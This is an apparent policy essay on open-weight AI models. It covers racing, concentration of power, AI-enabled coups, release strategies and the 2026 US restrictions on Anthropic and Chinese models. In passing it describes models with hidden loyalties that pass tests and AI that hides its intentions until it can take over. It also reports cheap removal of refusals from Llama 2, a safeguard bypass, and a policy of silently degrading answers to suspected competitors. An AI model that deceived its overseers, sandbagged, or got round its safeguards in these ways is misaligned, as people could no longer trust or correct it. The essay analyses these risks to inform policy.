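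A lasting slowdown would therefore have to include the companies that train the strongest open models, but not the millions of people who only download them. Several of these companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are Chinese, so an agreement among American companies would not cover them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

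Secrecy would also make an agreement harder to keep. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while a disaster caused by either would harm both. The firms can race forever only if the risk is low, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of capabilities reduced risk, but the teams in their model race once and have no agreement to monitor. A firm that has agreed to slow down needs to know whether its rivals are slowing down too. Krakovna noted in 2016 that it is difficult even to verify how much of its technical work a company shares. Evaluators inside the companies could help with verification if the followers admitted them too.

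Some followers might slow down without an agreement. People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing also increases the danger to the racer and makes its rivals more likely to race. If they are right, a leader may do better by slowing down, even without a promise from its rivals. Their argument is unlikely to persuade a follower that thinks the danger is small and sees a chance to take the lead.

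Such a follower might also stop being open. In the economic model of *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a company has more reason to keep its model closed the further ahead it is of the best open alternative. An open developer that passed the paused leaders and built a large lead could therefore decide to keep its next model closed.

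## Is control by a few the greater danger?

A developer that keeps its best model closed decides who may use it, whether its motive is safety or profit. Many open-source advocates fear a dominant AI as much as Alexander did in 2015, but they expect a company or a government to dominate through an AI that obeys it. They also think restricting access in the name of safety could bring this about.

### How restriction could create a monopoly

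Mark Zuckerberg made this argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, when Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models. He wrote that open models would stop power from concentrating in a few companies, and that wide deployment would let larger actors check smaller malicious ones. He relied on institutions with more computing power, where Altman in 2015 had relied on a well-meaning majority. Such institutions might protect people from a criminal group, but the argument does not cover cases where the bad actor is itself a large institution. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Meta had stepped back from advocating open source by mid-2026.

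In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he objects that a few companies now decide who can work at the frontier and which lines of research they may follow. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thinks the company was wrong to assume the decision was its to make. He adds that if scientists can reach the best systems only by joining a secretive laboratory, fewer people will be able to find its mistakes.

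Much of the concentration Konwinski describes comes from the cost of training. He puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, far beyond any university's budget. Even if every company published its weights, universities could study the models but couldn't train the next ones. Konwinski therefore rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons with its own chips, staff and access to the best models, funded jointly by governments, philanthropists and companies. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories. The commons could supply independent experts, but probably not an equal competitor.

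His precedent is the internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it. The comparison is only partly apt, because an ordinary computer can run the internet's protocols, while a frontier model needs a data centre. Open protocols also did not prevent a few companies from dominating search and online advertising.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, meaning that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei defended the company in an August 2026 post, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised it on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei wrote that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets.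 These exemptions would help a start-up, but not an open developer that had reached the frontier. For instance, a rule that required every frontier developer to monitor its users would rule out open weights for companies of any size. In the exchange that followed, Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

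### The restrictions of 2026

In March 2026 the US Department of War (the defence department) designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* records a conversation between Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute AI2, and Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on the Trump administration's AI action plan. Ball said the government had threatened to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut the company off from Nvidia's chips and Amazon's cloud services. Ball thought the government had no such power, and both men opposed the designation.

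The government next intervened on the afternoon of 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, and noted that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

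Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government it had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic answered that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Late in June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models.

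OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Accounts of the government's role differ. Altman told staff in a memo obtained by The Information, a technology publication, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement, quoted by Fortune (2026), says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. Altman also wrote that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI launched the model publicly in July, DW reports.

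These events strongly support the claim that users of a closed model depend on other people's permission. After one letter to one company, everybody lost access to a model within hours, while downloaded copies would have kept working. The events are weaker evidence that safety restrictions produce a monopoly. The ban lasted 18 days, Anthropic's other models stayed available, and customers could switch to its competitors. The pressure also came from a government, over the companies' objections, so it shows a danger of state power more than of corporate power.

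Foreign governments took notice. Kahn cites a report that the British government was assessing how losing American models would affect its economy and security. Ball said officials abroad already feared that an American president who was angry with Brazil, for example, might switch off Brazilian public services that ran on American models. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June. The order came too late in that period to explain much of the fall, and Dawn also mentions the rising cost of closed models.

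Open models may soon face such controls too. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments consider models like Mythos risky, China will not want them to be open either. A government can forbid companies to publish new weights, even though it cannot recall those already published.

### Coups with obedient AI

Some safety researchers fear the same kind of ruler. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country, including an established democracy. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI systems that replaced those people might carry out orders they would have refused.

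The table lists the three routes to power that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. The last column covers how published weights would affect each route, which is a separate question from theirs.

| Route | How it works | Likely effect of published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI workers | A political or military leader replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader | Little protection, since citizens' own AI would not command the army's, and no supplier could refuse the leader a model |
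| Hidden loyalties | Someone inside an AI project trains a model that passes its tests but later serves that person, for instance after an army installs it in robots | Some protection, if outsiders know how to find the loyalty and the published model is the one in use |
| Exclusive access | A few executives or officials keep the best systems for planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking | Strong protection, if the developer publishes its best model promptly |

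They recommend that AI projects enforce rules against using models to seize power, audit models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several groups. They want governments to set principles for official use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Publishing weights isn't among their main recommendations. Sharing systems with several groups could give a legislature or a court the same model as the executive without giving it to every criminal too.

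This would divide power without giving it to everyone, but it depends on the people at the top. They would have to give capable systems to the institutions meant to restrain them, and could later take those systems back. Nobody can take back published weights, which is an advantage of openness against a leader who is about to break the rules.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some AI governance plans would merge these efforts to stop companies from racing one another.

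Forethought expects a merger to reduce that racing, though regulation could too, and competing companies sometimes try to outdo each other on safety. The effect on a race with China is unclear. Combining the West's chips might lengthen its lead and leave more time to pause, but China might respond by centralising its own development. The effect on security against theft is also unclear, because a single project could be better protected but would be a more tempting target.

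The clearest effect of having a single project would be to concentrate power. The project would have no rivals with the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. And it would work more closely with the government than several projects could, at least because the president would not have to divide limited time among them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if a large enough intelligence explosion followed, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice.

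Designers could add safeguards to a single project, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Forethought doubts that the safeguards would last, because the project could abandon them once it was powerful. By contrast, a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive. Forethought's best guess is that a merger is "probably net bad", although it calls the question very uncertain.

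One objection, suggested by Carlsmith's argument about the number of actors, is that each additional project is another chance for somebody to build a dangerous system. But having several projects also makes it more likely that at least one finds a good method of control and shows the others that it works. This benefit may outweigh the added risk while people can still recover from a failure, but may no longer do so once a single failure could be catastrophic.

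Forethought's argument supports having several developers but doesn't require any of them to publish weights. Three or four closed companies under regulation would avoid most of the problems Forethought describes, and it also wants their weights to be hard to steal. Konwinski would call the same arrangement a frontier that people need permission to enter. His main concern is who can take part in research, while Forethought's is whether anyone can stop a group from seizing power.

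### Chips, hosting and the next model

Amodei also said in his August post that open models only partly address the concentration of power, because people still need computing power to train and run them. Lambert, who wants more open models, sees much the same obstacle. He guesses that turning an open model of two trillion parameters into something like Claude would take about 80 servers, costing $100,000 a day (more than $36 million a year), as well as good surrounding software and people who know how to build it. A government or a large company could afford this and become independent of the model's developer. Most other people would rent the model from a hosting company.

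The government could order a host to stop serving a model, much as it ordered Anthropic. But it would have to stop every host, including those abroad, and organisations with their own servers could keep running the model. Publishing weights therefore makes an existing model much harder to suppress, even if only a few thousand organisations can run it well.

Publishing a model's weights does less to spread control over future models, which still depend on the few companies that can pay for training and on their chip suppliers. This matters most in the case that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, where a few people keep a much stronger system for themselves. A rule that only permits open weights would not make them publish it.

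Open weights can also strengthen people who are already powerful. Lambert mentions the worry that the Department of War could take an open model and use it for any purpose. Anthropic could refuse the department certain uses because it controlled the model. The department tried to punish Anthropic for refusing, so this check was fragile, but with an open model no supplier could have refused. A dictator with enough chips could use published weights to replace soldiers and officials who might disobey.

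### Ball's fear of collective AI

Ball became interested in AI policy because he expected governments to want control of a technology that citizens would need to speak and act freely. He calls open weights "the insurance policy" against such control. But he dislikes the world that might follow if open models won.

He worries about who would pay. A company that gives its model away can't easily recover the rising cost of training it. Lambert suggested that many companies might eventually fund a shared model. Ball added that sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds could contribute, and said Yann LeCun considers such a global consortium inevitable. Ball called it "a socialist outcome" and thought it would probably be bad for the world, while Lambert thought it would produce worse AI. Ball doesn't say that a government would run the consortium. But if private companies could no longer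 make money from models, states might be the only funders left, and AI would become something the state provides.

But public funding would not give a state full control. A government that paid for an open model could not withdraw the copies or see what people did with them, as it could with a closed public service. It would still decide whether there was a next model and what it was for. Konwinski's mixture of public, philanthropic and company money would partly address this, because no single funder could end the project.

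Private companies may also have reasons to pay. A chip company, for example, might give models away to increase demand for its hardware. Lambert doubts this can last, since nobody has given away something that cost a trillion dollars to make. Ball would rather make training cheaper for outsiders through a financial market in computing power, where developers could buy it immediately or contract for it in advance, as companies do with electricity. Such a market might help medium-sized developers, but it wouldn't create more chips.

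Ball doesn't think closed models are safe from the state either. He doubted that the American government would nationalise the frontier laboratories, but said that doing so could be one of the most tyrannical things ever to happen in the country. A government could take over three closed companies far more easily than collect every copy of a published model. Ball and Lambert both want open models to exist alongside profitable closed ones, which would leave companies with a reason to invest and give everyone else a fallback.

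The better open models are, the more useful they are as a fallback. In March, Ball expected them to do badly for about five years and then do well. By May, Epoch's estimate of their average lag had grown only slightly, so his near-term pessimism has little support so far.

### Comparing the two failures

Rule by a few people requires AI that obeys them, whereas loss of control happens because AI obeys no one, so progress on one problem can make the other more likely. If developers learn to make AI follow any instruction, they remove the main technical obstacle to a coup. An AI that follows its owner's instructions but refuses to help anyone seize power illegally would reduce both risks, which is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar emphasize rules and audits.

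Which risk is greater depends on how likely people are to solve the problem of how to control AI. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a small group taking over if they solve it, and a 50 per cent chance of AI taking over if they don't. If the chance of solving it is 90 per cent, the risk of rule by a few is 9 per cent and the risk of AI takeover is 5 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, the risks are 5 and 25 per cent. Two people who agree about human nature and politics could therefore disagree about which risk is greater because one is more optimistic about engineering.

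The two failures can also happen together. People who use AI to seize power must let it act with little supervision, because most people who could supervise it would oppose the plan. If the AI has hidden goals of its own, this lack of supervision gives it a good opportunity to pursue them.

Extinction is worse than dictatorship in one way, because people living under a dictatorship might someday recover their freedom. Alexander relied on this when he wrote that even corporate rule would not be nearly as bad as extinction. But past dictatorships have often ended because soldiers refused to shoot, a ruler died without a strong successor or a foreign army won. A regime with loyal AI could do without soldiers who might refuse, and could more easily survive its ruler's death. If it were worldwide, it would also have no foreign enemies. Losing control of AI might not cause extinction either, so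 it is not certain which failure would be worse. Forethought regards concentrated power as a major way humanity could lose much of the value of its future.

The case for openness depends partly on which danger is worse. Suppose publishing the best models lowers the risk of rule by a few by *a* percentage points and raises the risk of losing control by *b*. If rule by a few is *k* times as bad as losing control, publishing is better when *k* × *a* is greater than *b*.

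| Reduction in the risk of rule by a few | Increase in the risk of losing control | Publishing is better if rule by a few is |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 2 points | More than a third as bad as losing control |
| 2 points | 2 points | Worse than losing control |
| 1 point | 4 points | More than four times as bad as losing control |

Somebody who thinks losing control of AI is twice as bad as rule by a few would publish only in the first case. Somebody with the opposite weighting would publish in the first two. Neither would publish in the last case, which is roughly what happens if a few actors keep control of chips and training, because publishing does too little against concentrated power to justify the added danger. Publishing could instead reduce both risks if outside researchers used the weights to work out how to control AI, or increase both if dictators made more use of them than anyone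 else. The calculation also leaves out misuse by individuals, which counts further against publishing.

A developer might also share its models only with courts, legislatures, universities and rival laboratories. Suppose this lowers the risk of rule by a few by 4 points and raises the risk of losing control by half a point, while publishing lowers the first risk by 6 points and raises the second by 2. Someone who considers the two failures equally bad would publish, because the net benefit is 4 from publishing and 3.5 from selective sharing. Someone who thinks losing control is twice as bad would share selectively, because counting rule by a few at half weight makes the net benefits 1 and 1.5.

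## What release policy follows from each set of assumptions?

Selective sharing is one of several policies between keeping a model secret and publishing everything about it. They differ in who gets the model and in how much the developer can still change if the model later proves dangerous.

### The release options

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that only the developer can access to systems whose components are all public. The table adapts her range to the options in use or under discussion in 2026.

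| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Almost everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Service for selected customers | Organisations the developer approves | Their access, at any time |
| Public service | Anyone with an account | Anyone's access, and flaws in the model, but not the answers users have saved |
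| Private copies | Organisations that sign a contract | The legal right to keep a copy, though the developer must trust the holder to delete it |
| Delayed open weights | Selected defenders first, then everyone | The plan to publish, until the day of publication |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Nothing already published |
| Fully open | Anyone, with the code and data needed to train a similar model | Nothing already published, including the training method |

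A model can do harm even when its developer keeps it internal. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. A public service also gives competitors answers that they can keep permanently and use to train their own models.

A developer can move down the table at any time, but it cannot move back up after publishing the weights. Waiting is therefore useful if the developer expects to learn something in the meantime. Suppose that publishing a model brings a benefit of 10 if it is harmless and a loss of 50 if it is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 10 per cent. Publishing at once is worth 4 on average. Suppose also that six months of testing would reduce the benefit by a fifth, to 8. If the tests always exposed a harmful model, waiting would be worth 7.2 on average. If they exposed only one harmful model in five, waiting would be worth 3.2,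 and the developer would do better to publish at once.

If the chance of harm were 20 per cent, however, publishing at once would lose 2 on average, so a developer without good tests should not publish.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes delayed release as part of a bargain. The leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had approved each one. Each model would have to be competitive with Chinese models, safe to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. The paper concedes that few models may meet all these conditions.

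### How well safeguards survive publication

Nobody can reverse a release, because each downloaded copy works without contacting the developer, and the developer doesn't know where the copies are. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer can enforce it only against people it can identify.

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests, filters questions and answers, keeps records of each account and employs people to investigate suspicious ones. If the developer publishes the weights, only the training goes with them, and it is cheap to reverse. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed most refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

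A developer that expects this needs to know what its model can do once somebody has removed the refusals. OpenAI studied the question before it published gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss added at most a little to what people could already do in biology. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

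This is much better evidence than a test of the model with its refusals in place. But the result depends on how well OpenAI's researchers imitated an attacker, and attackers can use training methods invented after the release. OpenAI also judged the result against its own risk level and against models that were already public, so the next developer can include gpt-oss in the baseline for the same comparison.

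Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with about 7 billion parameters. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as other safeguards had withstood. They performed no worse on unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, so an attacker could make up for some of the missing knowledge with a search tool.

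The training required little computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so 300 million tokens would occupy a single Nvidia H100 chip for about nine hours. Collecting the text might be harder for an amateur, though probably not for a state laboratory. Filtering is also less promising against hacking than against biological weapons, because repairing software requires knowledge of how it fails.

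Filtering also takes the knowledge away from legitimate scientists. Modular training is meant to avoid this by confining a type of knowledge to certain parts of the model, which the developer can leave out of the published version. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Igor Shilov and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as after a standard removal method. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Amodei cited newer research on modular training by Anthropic and the AI company AE Studio. He wrote only that such methods may be promising, and he wanted tests of whether they reduce the risk enough.

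### From assumptions to policies

The next table combines three assumptions: the size of the leader's advantage, how fast its capabilities reach others, and whether attack or defence gains more from better AI. The first two are separate because a follower four months behind may be nearly as capable as the leader when progress is slow, but far less capable when it is fast. The policies apply to the most capable models. A model that adds nothing to what is already public is safe to publish under any of these assumptions.

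| Leader's advantage | Diffusion | Favoured side | Policy for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Fast | Defence | Publish the weights promptly, with safeguards that deter casual misuse |
| Small | Fast | Attack | Seek an agreement among all developers of comparable models, and meanwhile strengthen defences and control physical materials |
| Small | Slow | Defence | Publish the weights, because most defenders would otherwise wait a long time |
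| Small | Slow | Attack | Keep dangerous models closed, and use the delay to prepare defences |
| Large | Fast | Defence | Publish after a short head start for defenders, so that others can check the leader |
| Large | Fast | Attack | Give defenders access at once, and delay publication until protections are in place |
| Large | Slow | Defence | Share the best model with independent institutions, and publish older ones on a fixed schedule |
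| Large | Slow | Attack | Keep the model closed, and put the developer under strong outside supervision |

In the second row, everyone who fears misuse has a reason to oppose publication, but one company's restraint barely delays the first release. Suppose five companies can train comparable models, and each would publish one at a random time, after a year on average. The public would then wait an average of 2.4 months for the first release. If only the most cautious company withheld its model, the average wait would be 3 months, about 18 days longer, and that company would lose whatever benefits it expected from publishing. If four companies withheld theirs, the average wait would be a year.

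A developer that accepts the assumptions in this row might therefore publish its model while campaigning for a rule against publication. This is consistent, though it looks hypocritical, provided the model adds little to what others are about to release. But if all five companies reason this way, together they will produce the harm that each expects from the others. Only a policy that covers all five can prevent this. If no such policy is possible, governments have to rely on measures that work after a release, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

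The seventh row describes a company far ahead of competitors who are slow to catch up, in a world where defences generally hold. Criminals with open models are a small danger, and the main danger is the company itself or a government that takes it over. If capability doubles every four months and the company publishes each model a year late, the public's best model will always be one-eighth as capable as the company's. With a four-month delay, it would be half as capable. The delay determines how well other people's systems could restrain the leader.

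Such a company has little commercial reason to share its advantage, so somebody would have to force it to share while it was still too weak to refuse. The policy also depends on the model doing what its users want. If nobody knows how to control the model, publishing it could spread the danger the policy is meant to contain. This is why the recommendation in the table is to give the newest model only to institutions that can study and supervise it.

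People who expect control to be hard have a reason to delay publication in every row, but if control is hard, Carlsmith's argument implies that closed models would also be unsafe. People who consider rule by a few the worst outcome would publish sooner, especially when the leader's advantage is large.

### How OpenAI and Meta changed their policies

OpenAI set out in 2015 to share its work, but in February 2019 it published only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It then released larger versions in stages, and released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-3 came out in 2020 as a paid service. OpenAI said that the income would fund research, that few small companies could run such a large model, and that a service made it easier to respond to misuse.

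In March 2023 Sutskever told The Verge, of OpenAI's early policy of sharing its research, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that AI would become too powerful to publish. Competition then pushed the company toward openness. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1, Altman wrote in an online discussion that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that open source was not the company's highest priority. OpenAI published gpt-oss that August.

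OpenAI also signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights. But according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, it had urged the government to restrict its Chinese rivals. Its practice has been more consistent than its statements, since it has sold its best models as a service since 2020 and has published weights only for less capable ones.

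Meta shared the first Llama model with approved researchers in February 2023, and copies leaked online within about a week. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 that July. In a 2024 essay, Zuckerberg defended this policy with arguments about safety and the balance of power, but he also pointed out that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models. Publishing the weights therefore cost Meta less than it would have cost OpenAI.

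In July 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would pursue superintelligence, and wrote that the new safety concerns would require it to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, then published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) links to Muse Glimmer as an example of a model that can run on a personal device.

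Meta and OpenAI have arrived at much the same policy of keeping their most capable models closed and releasing weaker ones openly. Doing so makes sense for both safety and profit, so the companies' behaviour is poor evidence of which one motivated them.

### Why Alexander would wait

Alexander, whose 2015 essay attacked OpenAI's plan, returned to the subject in August 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He writes that he and the other early critics did not yet know about compute, training or scaling. They imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak, letting anyone who obtained it run a frontier laboratory. In fact, people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it in the same way, which he finds less frightening.

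He now describes himself as neutral. He doubts that open weights will be sustainable in the long term, but he would let events make this clear and would not campaign for a ban. He gives separate reasons relating to loss of control and to misuse.

On loss of control, he argues that nobody, including the large companies, knows how to align AI, so amateurs with open models are not undermining an existing solution. If the companies do find one, he expects them to be about six months ahead of the best open model. Their aligned systems could use that time to warn people and prepare defences, and he thinks defence would still have the advantage afterwards.

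His argument about misuse is political. He thinks societies hate preparing for a disaster but react strongly, even excessively, once one has begun, citing COVID-19 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. He concludes that campaigners should demand action in advance only where the first visible harm would come too late. A takeover by superintelligent AI meets this condition, since a clever system would hide its intentions until it could win. Hacking doesn't, because criminals would cause perhaps billions of dollars of damage and the government would then step in.

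He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks, with less confidence. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An early attack might then kill two people instead of one, which would be enough to cause a ban. Until then, safety campaigners would not have wasted their influence on a fight they would lose, and users would keep AI that belongs to them.

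Alexander himself names the strongest objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempted attack while AI still gives attackers only modest help. Going from making attackers twice as effective to making them a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If attempts happen at random, at an average of *a* per year, and the nine doublings take *t* years, the chance of no attempt in that time is *e*<sup>−*at*</sup>, which is higher the faster AI improves.

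| Time for attackers' effectiveness to double | Length of the warning period | Chance of no attempt, at one every two years | Chance of no attempt, at two a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 years | 22% | 0.3% |
| 2 months | 18 months | 47% | 5% |
| 1 month | 9 months | 69% | 22% |

Alexander answers that AI would also make attempts more frequent, a move from the table's third column to its fourth. He adds that hacking alone would probably alarm governments first. Both replies are plausible, but the table shows they are much weaker if progress accelerates. An attempt also has to become known, and investigators have to discover that AI helped.

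Published models can't be recalled, which raises a further problem for his plan. Suppose attackers need a year to prepare, and new models become twice as effective every four months. By the time of the attack, developers could have published models eight times as effective as the one the attackers used. A ban would prevent the next release but leave all of those models in circulation. Waiting for a first harm is therefore safer for hacking, where attacks are frequent and quickly noticed, than for biology.

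His political theory is also uncertain. He counts the reaction to the Hugging Face attack as evidence for it, but the White House accord that followed in September was voluntary, and Congress was still working on bills about frontier models in December.

### The letter and Anthropic's three measures

The dispute of July 2026 began with the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that American officials discussed sanctioning Chinese makers of open models, putting them on a trade blacklist, and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that an official also claimed Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed that claim.

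The letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" appeared on 24 July, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to Microsoft. It asked policymakers to:

- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation;
- avoid "premature restrictions on open models" that would reduce competition or drive innovation abroad;
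- treat distillation as a normal technique, and deal with unlawful copying through narrow legal and commercial rules.

The letter, which Nvidia published with an initial, shorter list of signatories, acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is close to Alexander's position and has the same weakness, because protections adopted after a harm cannot recall the model that caused it.

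Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that the signatories acted only on principle. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, would welcome lower prices. OpenAI may have feared a precedent for government control over which models companies can offer. These motives help explain who signed, but they don't make the signatories' argument wrong.

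Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Amodei wrote in his statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". In his view, banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build better models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. The most dangerous of these might be a secret model available only to an army and a security service, so a policy on open weights would not affect it.

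He proposed three other measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should stop smuggling. He considers this the most direct way to keep China from overtaking it.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Distillation lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow, and so partly evade the chip controls.
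- **Mandatory testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the tests would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too.

Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, charges in his headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". He regards distillation as learning from what others have produced. He has little sympathy for Anthropic's complaints because the company trained its own models on other people's work and paid a large settlement over pirated books. He also doubts that Moonshot could have built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5, which had been available only briefly and was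 offline for part of that time.

Alexander points out that Anthropic's statement supports open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to be capable of dangerous hacking within a year. He could not find an answer to this in the statement, except that readers are left to draw the obvious conclusion.

Calling chip controls and limits on distillation a ban is an exaggeration. They would make Chinese open models weaker and probably later, but anyone could still publish what they managed to train, and American developers could publish as before. Mandatory testing could amount to a ban, depending on what a model had to do to pass:

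| Standard for passing | Likely result for open models |
|---|---|
| The model is safe with its safeguards on | Most could pass, although users can remove the safeguards |
| With its safeguards removed, the model adds little to what people can already obtain | Followers could often publish, but a model that set a new record in a dangerous field could not |
| With its safeguards removed, the model has no dangerous capability | The most capable models would fail, and within a few years so might most useful ones |

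Amodei doesn't choose between these standards in his statement. A rule that sounds neutral might apply the first standard to closed models, whose developers can maintain the safeguards, and the third to open ones. Supporters could justify this by the difference in risk, but the rule would make the most capable open models illegal. Masnick's charge would be largely right about such a rule, but mostly wrong about one that used the second standard.

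### American decisions on Chinese open models

The US government considered strong restrictions on Chinese open models several times in 2026 but postponed or dropped them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After the industry protested in July, officials set aside the options they had discussed and worked on making American models more competitive instead.

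On 4 August, the White House told companies that its voluntary programme for testing new models would not cover open-weight ones, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The newspaper called this a setback for Amodei. The government can still examine an open model without its developer's help, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but if it finds a problem once the weights are public, it can only warn people.

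*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower response of limits on government purchases, support for American competitors and technical defences by AI companies. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from altering the earlier part of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract Claude's reasoning. Listing a Chinese company would not directly stop Americans from downloading its models, because the Entity List restricts what companies may send to the listed firm.

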